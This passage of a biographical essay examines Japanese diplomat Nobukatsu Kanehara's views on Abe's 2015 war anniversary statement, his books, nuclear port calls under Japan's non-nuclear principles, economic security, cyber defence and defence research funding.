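On 14 August 2015, while the upper house was still debating the bills, Abe issued a statement on the seventieth anniversary of the end of the war. The cabinet adopted it, as earlier cabinets had adopted Tomiichi Murayama's statement in 1995 and Junichiro Koizumi's in 2005. Foreign governments and the press were waiting to see whether Abe would repeat four terms from those statements: aggression, colonial rule, deep remorse and apology. He used all four, as Sheila Smith noted that day for the Council on Foreign Relations (2015).

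Abe's statement began with Western colonialism, which spurred Japan to modernise, and Japan's victory over Russia in 1905, which he said had encouraged colonised peoples. After the First World War, it said, Japan at first joined the movement to outlaw war. Then the Depression came, Western empires closed their economies, and Japan tried to break out of its isolation by force. With the seizure of Manchuria, it became a challenger to the new international order and took the wrong course. Abe said that the apologies of earlier cabinets would stand, but that generations with no part in the war should not have to keep apologising.

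Kanehara's documented role in the statement was attending meetings of the advisory panel that Abe set up to prepare for the anniversary. Minutes list him among the officials present on 25 February, 13 March, 2 April, 22 April, 22 May and 25 June. The panel agreed to publish its discussions without naming speakers, and the minutes do not show whether he spoke. *Interpreting Abe's War Anniversary Statement*, a discussion among three panel members, presents the statement as based on the panel's report of 6 August. These sources do not establish who drafted the statement. In his interview, Kanehara explains his understanding of the text but does not claim to have written it.

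### His reading of the statement

Kanehara finds two main ideas in the 70th anniversary statement. Japan should reflect on its wrongs from its present position as a leader of the liberal order, and historians should judge its conduct against a world whose own morals matured during the twentieth century. He compares the old international order to a two-storey house, with Western empires upstairs and the colonies of Asia and Africa below. After 1945, decolonisation and the end of legal racial discrimination turned the house into a bungalow. Japan was wrong to try to overturn the order by force from the 1930s, when its military escaped civilian control. But he thinks the Japanese were right, even before the war, to want an international society in which race, religion and ethnicity did not matter.

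The best evidence for such an ideal is Japan's 1919 proposal to put racial equality into the Covenant of the League of Nations. Most of the delegates who voted supported it, but Woodrow Wilson, who chaired the meeting, ruled that it needed unanimity. But the proposal covered the citizens of member states, and that same spring Japan was violently suppressing an independence movement in Korea, which it had annexed in 1910. Kanehara's account has no obvious place for Japan's own colonies.

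Historians on the panel had raised this problem in Kanehara's presence. On 25 June Masashi Haneda, a historian at the University of Tokyo, said Japan had been an empire like those of the West and should not overemphasize being in Asia. At the same meeting Masayuki Yamauchi rejected the idea that Japan deserved credit for the independence of Western colonies, since every empire was going to break up anyway. Kanehara does not claim such credit for Japan, and he agrees with them that Japan's course in the 1930s was a mistake, but his account gives Japan's intentions more weight than theirs do. Abe's line about the war with Russia has the same problem, because that war led directly to Japan's control of Korea.

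Other critics concentrated on the language. In a linguistic analysis, *安倍首相の戦後70年談話について* ("On Prime Minister Abe's 70th anniversary statement"), Najima (2016) concluded that Abe played down his own involvement and borrowed other people's words to evade responsibility. This is clearest in the apology, where Abe said that Japan had repeatedly apologised but did not offer a new apology himself. Watanabe (2015), in *Prime Minister Abe's Statement on the 70th Anniversary*, was more favourable and thought many people had accepted the statement's remorse and its adherence to past apologies. Kanehara complains that parts of the press wrote about the four keywords and ignored the view of history around them. He has a point, but it mattered to the countries Japan had invaded or ruled who was apologising and for what.

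China's foreign ministry said Japan should have stated its responsibility for the war clearly and apologised sincerely instead of being evasive. The South Korean president, Park Geun-hye, said the next day that the statement fell short of expectations, but she noted Abe's promise to uphold earlier apologies and asked Japan to match it with actions. Kanehara attributes such reactions to domestic politics. He argues that after market reforms weakened communist ideology, the Chinese Communist Party began justifying its rule with the story of its victory over Japan, and that it also uses history to put pressure on Tokyo. This may well explain why the subject keeps coming up, but it is not an answer to the complaint about evasiveness.

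He later overstated the statement's reception, claiming that it won strong support at home and acknowledgement elsewhere in Asia. A Kyodo poll found that 44% of Japanese approved of it and 37% disapproved, a better result than the security laws ever had but not a consensus.

The statement also said little about the military's independence from the cabinet, the cause of the war that matters most to Kanehara. Abe said only that Japan's political system had failed to act as a brake. In a message his office published in 2025, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba observed that none of the three anniversary statements had examined in depth why Japan could not avoid the war.

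## Teaching, books and public arguments since 2019

Kanehara is executive director of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, which says he was a professor at Doshisha University from 2020 to March 2025 and lists him at Reitaku University as of April 2025. In Japanese sources, the Doshisha post appears as a special visiting professorship. In the 2022–2023 academic year he was a visiting fellow at Perry World House and held a Japan Foundation fellowship at the Center for East Asian Studies. He is also a senior advisor to The Asia Group, which sells advice on Japanese security priorities and politics, so he has a commercial as well as an academic interest in these subjects.

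The government has asked for his views at least once. On 2 February 2022, officials preparing a new National Security Strategy met Kanehara and four other experts, including Shinichi Kitaoka and Kenichiro Sasae, a former administrative vice-minister of MOFA, to discuss Japan's present and future strategic environment. The Cabinet Secretariat's notice shows that the head of the NSS and both deputies attended, but it does not record what anyone advised.

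Later that year Kanehara gave the keynote at a symposium of the NLI Research Institute, an insurance company's think tank. He argued that Japan should double its defence budget to about 10 trillion yen, or 2% of GDP, because the United States regarded that as a fair share. He thought the government would have to consider raising taxes, and he opposed reaching the target by relabelling other ministries' spending as defence. In its strategy documents of December 2022, the government planned 43 trillion yen of defence spending over five years. Abe had also campaigned for a large increase, so the plan is not evidence of Kanehara's influence.

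In the same lecture, Kanehara was unusually frank about how hard it is to advise a leader. While explaining why nobody had warned Vladimir Putin about Ukraine, he said that Japanese officials also find it harder to speak up once a prime minister has served five or ten years. Those who had been there from the start still went in to speak to the prime minister, he said, but nervously. He thereby conceded much of what critics of the prime minister's control over appointments had said, although he had defended that control in 2020.

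It is less clear whether he had any part in the 2026 revision of the security documents. Prime Minister Takaichi's government set up a panel of fifteen experts for the revision in April. *「自衛隊と民間の一体化が必要」* ("The armed forces and the private sector must become one") (Mariko Tsuji, 2026) lists among its members Sasae, the presidents of NEC and the Yomiuri Shimbun, and a former head of the joint staff. Kanehara is probably not a member, because in August a news agency identified him only as a former official, and he talked about what an expert panel should do, which would be odd for someone on one.

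### Books

Kanehara returned to the subject of his 2011 book on grand strategy, *戦略外交原論* ("Principles of strategic diplomacy"), in a chapter of *Japan's World Power* (2019), edited by Guibourg Delamotte. His first book after retiring was *歴史の教訓* ("Lessons of history"), which Shinchosha published in May 2020. According to the publisher's summary, Kanehara reviews modern Japan's history to set out its future strategy. The subtitle contains the phrase "the essence of failure", which is also the title of a well-known study of Japan's wartime military defeats.

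In his interview that autumn, Kanehara said he expected China to keep growing stronger and to prefer an international order with itself at the top. The strategy was therefore for Japan to gain friends and have fewer enemies until it could deal with China as an equal. The American alliance would come first, followed by Australia and India, Southeast Asian countries and the European democracies. He also wanted to stay on good terms with Russia.

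In the 2022 lecture, Kanehara put limits on this plan. He credited Abe with seeing early that India was moving towards the West as China moved away, but he did not expect India to fight in a war over Taiwan. Apart from the United States, he thought only Japan and Australia mattered militarily in the region. He had lost his hopes for Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and he spoke of Putin's nuclear threats as an example that China might follow.

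*安全保障戦略* ("Security strategy"), published by Nikkei in April 2021, is nearly twice as long, at 429 pages. The publisher calls it a textbook, and its chapters are numbered as lectures. The first four are about organisation: the return of political leadership in security policy, the new prime minister's office, the creation of the NSC and the creation of the NSS. Probably only a former official would begin a book on strategy this way, but it fits his view of civilian control. Later parts cover economic security, intelligence, territory and disputes over history.

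The author's note in the library record for this book lists Kanehara as head of the legal affairs division in MOFA's old Treaties Bureau, so he had experience of international law well before his short time as director-general. The note also supports The Asia Group's statement that he headed the Japan-U.S. Security Treaty Division.

In March 2022 Shinchosha published *核兵器について、本音で話そう* ("Let's talk frankly about nuclear weapons"), a discussion among Kanehara, the journalist Masakatsu Ota, the retired general Koichiro Bansho and Takamizawa, who had been the other deputy head of the NSS. They discuss what Japan should do when several thousand Chinese, North Korean and Russian nuclear missiles can reach it.

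### The case for nuclear port calls

Since 1967 Japan has promised not to possess, produce or permit the entry of nuclear weapons, while relying on the United States to deter a nuclear attack. Kanehara wants to change the third of these non-nuclear principles so that American ships carrying nuclear weapons can call at Japanese ports.

He set out most of the reasoning in his 2022 lecture. Russia had invaded a neighbour and then threatened to use nuclear weapons if anyone interfered. Kanehara feared that in a war over Taiwan, Xi Jinping might also threaten a nuclear strike on Japan if its forces joined in or it let the Americans use their bases. He thought the American troops in Japan gave it a good deal of protection, because the United States would certainly avenge them. He worried more about a base with only Japanese troops. A tactical nuclear weapon, designed for the battlefield, can be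 a half or a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States has no policy of always answering one with another, and he expected it to keep using conventional weapons if it were winning with them.

Kanehara sees half of the nuclear problem as trust between an ally that has the weapons and an ally that does not. He complained that Japanese and American officials held study meetings on the subject but that politicians had never taken it up. He praised Abe for calling for a debate on nuclear sharing, the NATO arrangement in which allies host American bombs and help plan their use. But he thought sharing was too difficult for Japan, politically and technically, and looked instead at which American weapons might enter the country.

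| American weapon | Kanehara's view in 2022 |
|---|---|
| B61 bombs carried by F-35 aircraft | Of little use to Japan, which does not face a mass tank invasion |
| Low-yield warheads on Trident missiles | Unusable against a nuclear power, which could not tell them from strategic warheads |
| Intermediate-range missiles on land | Would frighten China and North Korea, but some community in Japan would have to accept them |
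| Intermediate-range missiles on submarines | The best choice, but the US Navy disliked handling them and President Biden had refused to bring them back |

He preferred submarines because they would fire from the open sea and enter Japanese ports only to refuel and rest. Japan would not have to negotiate over when to launch, and he did not think such a port call really amounted to bringing nuclear weapons into the country. He urged Japan to ask Washington to revive the missile.

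By August 2026, Kanehara thought the United States would probably deploy nuclear-armed cruise missiles at sea in the second half of the 2030s and that ships carrying them would visit Japan, according to Jiji Press' *Nuke-Armed Ship's Call on Japan to Help Deter China* (2026). He proposed that Japan either abolish its ban on nuclear weapons entering the country or replace it with a promise not to let an adversary attack Japan with a nuclear weapon. He thought America's strategic nuclear weapons were too destructive to be a believable threat. If China kept building tactical nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, he wanted Tokyo to discuss with Washington whether the United States would use its own tactical nuclear weapons to defend Japan.

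Kanehara's proposal goes further than his argument requires. An exception for port calls would be enough for submarines, but abolishing the principle would also remove a barrier to land-based missiles, which he had said would raise tensions. Using Japanese ports would help the submarines stay in the region, and a public refusal during a crisis would expose a split between the allies. These are reasonable grounds for allowing visits, but they do not prove his claim that deterrence depends on port calls, since by his own account the submarines would fire from the open sea.

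His case for honesty is stronger. The United States neither confirms nor denies that a particular ship has nuclear weapons, yet Japan's government says that visiting American warships carry none. Kanehara says this "can be called a 'lie'". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how secret understandings and flexible interpretations reconciled the ban with American operations during the Cold War. Until mid-1992, Japan regularly received ships that might have carried nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Kanehara does not think the question is pressing today, because the United States stopped deploying tactical nuclear weapons at sea after the Cold War. But this history also suggests that deterrence can work alongside an official ban, as long as neither government looks too closely at whether the ban is being followed.

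### Objections and government policy

The government already allows for a possible exception. In March 2010 Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, told the Diet that an emergency might arise in which Japan could not be kept safe without a temporary nuclear port call. He said the government of the day would then stake its survival on the decision and explain it to the public. Akira Kawasaki (2026), an anti-nuclear campaigner, quotes the answer in *非核三原則と原潜* ("The three non-nuclear principles and nuclear submarines"). Jiji Press reports Kanehara's complaint that this "is not enough" because it leaves open who would decide. Okada did say that the cabinet in office would decide, but he left the decision itself open, so neither an enemy nor an ally can be sure what a future cabinet would choose.

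Opponents do not want the exception at all. On 9 August 2026, the anniversary of the atomic bombing, the mayor of Nagasaki called nuclear weapons an "absolute evil" and urged the government to keep the three principles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November a ninety-year-old survivor named Yamakawa told the Nagasaki broadcaster NCC (2026) that exceptions tend to gain a force of their own. He thought Japan should focus on preventing such an emergency, because each side's military build-up makes the other more suspicious and leads it to build more. Kanehara would presumably answer that China is building up its forces whatever Japan does.

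Kawasaki also argues that one cabinet cannot rewrite the principles without a debate in the Diet, which has repeatedly and unanimously affirmed them since 1971. He wants Japan to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons instead. Kanehara agrees that a debate is needed but disagrees about the result. He told Jiji Press that the issue divides the nation and that Takaichi would fail if she seemed to be forcing a change through. He wanted an expert panel to debate it openly, with the government going ahead only if a majority supported it. He was more cautious here than he had been about the 2015 security laws.

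Before taking office, Takaichi asked whether Japan would really turn away nuclear-armed American warships in a crisis that threatened its people, according to Adnkronos' *Takaichi Refrains from Denying Revision of Nonnuclear Principles* (2026). As prime minister she has been more careful. In November 2025 she told the Diet she could not yet say whether the wording of the nonnuclear principles would stay the same (The Japan Times, 2025). In Hiroshima the following August she said her government was firmly maintaining them, though Kawasaki noticed that she did not promise to keep doing so.

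The ruling parties have not agreed on a position. In June 2026 Ishin, the Liberal Democrats' coalition partner, called for a "realistic" examination of the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, while the Liberal Democrats' own proposal did not mention the non-nuclear principles. On 14 October Takaichi told a Diet committee that there was room to reconsider the wording. She has ruled out nuclear sharing and Japanese nuclear weapons. In a study for the French research institute Ifri, Albessard (2026) finds that interest in nuclear sharing is growing even though the government officially rejects it.

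NCC reported that by mid-November the government was considering a plan to keep all three principles but include in the new security documents an emergency exception to the ban on entry. A senior official said the government could not keep citing Okada's answer forever and wanted its own wording. The plan would formalize much the same position that Kanehara considers inadequate. He wants Japan to commit to accepting ships in peacetime without knowing what they carry, which the plan would not do.

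The process has not met his conditions either. Tsuji reports that the government publishes only summaries of the expert panel's discussions, which do not identify the speakers. The panel was due to report in early December, and the government intended to finish the revision by the end of 2026.

### Economic security

Kanehara's other main argument since retiring is that Japan can no longer treat trade and technology as separate from defence. At the time of his 2020 interview, the United States was cutting ties with China in semiconductors and telecommunications. Kanehara thought this could not be fully effective unless the whole West took part, and that only a united West would send China a strong message. He wanted Japan to keep making this case in Washington and other Western capitals.

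In a 2022 lecture, Kanehara gave a more practical reason for acting together. China dominates the refining of several scarce metals. When Germany or another country tries to build a refinery elsewhere, he said, China increases supply, the price collapses and the new plant fails. He named no plant that had failed this way, but his reasoning is sound. A private company cannot run at a loss for years to break a monopoly, so governments would have to share the cost or guarantee buyers. Kanehara recommended finding other suppliers, building stockpiles and sharing information.

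He also recalled 2010, when Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain whose boat had hit coast guard vessels, and China responded by stopping rare earth exports to Japan. He still supported free trade, but with some production brought home in fields such as semiconductors, where a war over Taiwan could stop supplies to the whole world.

Kanehara was fairly tolerant of copying technology. The Americans once copied British textile machinery, he said, and Toyota's founder took American cars apart to study them. But he objected to China's methods because the state organises them on such a scale, using spies, hackers, students, joint ventures, company takeovers and very high salaries for foreign engineers. He approved of Japan's tighter checks on foreign investors who buy 1% or more of a Japanese company, and of its 2022 economic security legislation. He described the legislation as four new laws,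 but it was one law with four parts, covering secret patents, supply chains, the safety of essential infrastructure, and research partnerships between government and business.

The other speakers at the symposium showed how far the West was from the unity he wanted. Mari Yamamoto of FRONTEO, a Japanese data-analysis company, said that Western supply chains had hardly separated from China's. Yasuhide Yajima, the institute's chief economist, cited a survey of company presidents in which 55.7% thought doing business in China was becoming riskier but only 3.2% planned to reduce China's share of their business over the next ten years. He added that American companies had cut their planned investment in China while Washington was tightening its rules, then increased it sharply in 2021 once they knew what was forbidden.

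Kazuto Suzuki, a University of Tokyo specialist in economic security, proposed concentrating on the most strategically important goods, such as rare earths, batteries and semiconductors. He said that controlling Japan's supply of T-shirts would give nobody much power over the country. His proposal is compatible with Kanehara's approach, and governments could agree on it more easily than on a general separation from China, though they would still have to decide which goods to include.

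### Cyber defence, AI and military research

Kanehara's documented remarks on AI are brief and concern particular uses. In 2022 he said that finding hostile software in a country's internet traffic requires AI, because people would need hundreds of millions of years to read that much data. He also said that AI can reveal much about Chinese influence over suppliers from public information alone. Yamamoto demonstrated this with her company's software, which searched about 20,000 direct and indirect suppliers of the carmaker Tesla and found a route by which products from SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker under American restrictions, could reach Tesla.

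Kanehara called cyber defence the biggest hole in Japan's defences. He gave Japan top marks for protecting an event like the Tokyo Olympics, but the lowest mark for its ability to withstand the Chinese or Russian military. He feared that an attack could black out Okinawa and immobilise Japanese and American forces before the fighting began. In 2018 the government had decided to build a proper cyber force, starting with 90 people. Kanehara had expected it to have about 9,000 after five years, but found only 500. He blamed a law against unauthorised computer access, which applied to the armed forces in peacetime and stopped them from following attackers back into the attackers' systems.

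He proposed a cybersecurity bureau of 200 to 300 people in the Cabinet Secretariat, with about 10,000 specialists under it. Military staff would also hold posts there so they could protect power companies and banks as well as their own networks. Sensors would copy traffic into a government supercomputer, which he said would not violate the secrecy of communications because nobody could read it all. But a government that stores everyone's messages can search them later, and people would reasonably want independent limits on that power. In 2025 the Diet passed a law that lets the police and the armed forces disable servers used in serious attacks, removing part of the obstacle he had complained about.

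He also wanted to change how Japan pays for research. By his figures, the American government spends about 20 trillion yen a year on research and development, half of it through the Pentagon. Japan's government spends about 4 trillion yen, and its defence ministry receives only 160 billion. He wanted the ministry to have about 1 trillion yen a year, much of it for private laboratories doing work too risky for the market. Some projects would fail, but the successes would help industry as well as the armed forces.

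He cited the vaccine company Moderna as an example of what such money can do, saying it grew out of Pentagon-funded research after the anthrax attacks in the United States. He was wrong about the company's origins. Private investors backed Moderna from its founding in 2010, and it won its first large Pentagon research grant in 2013. He also mentioned the internet, which is a better example.

Kanehara holds universities largely responsible for the gap. He said that nearly all of the government's research money goes to academics who refuse to work with the defence ministry, and he traced their refusal to Japan's defeat, the American occupation and a later turn to the left. He also complained that earlier programmes were presented as helping national security, but that this aim was dropped once they had their budgets. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers,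 gave a different reason in 2017, saying it worried that defence ministry funding would let officials interfere in the direction of research and restrict what scientists could publish. Sending the money to company laboratories, as Kanehara proposed, would avoid some of that conflict but do little for the basic research that Japan carries out mainly in universities.
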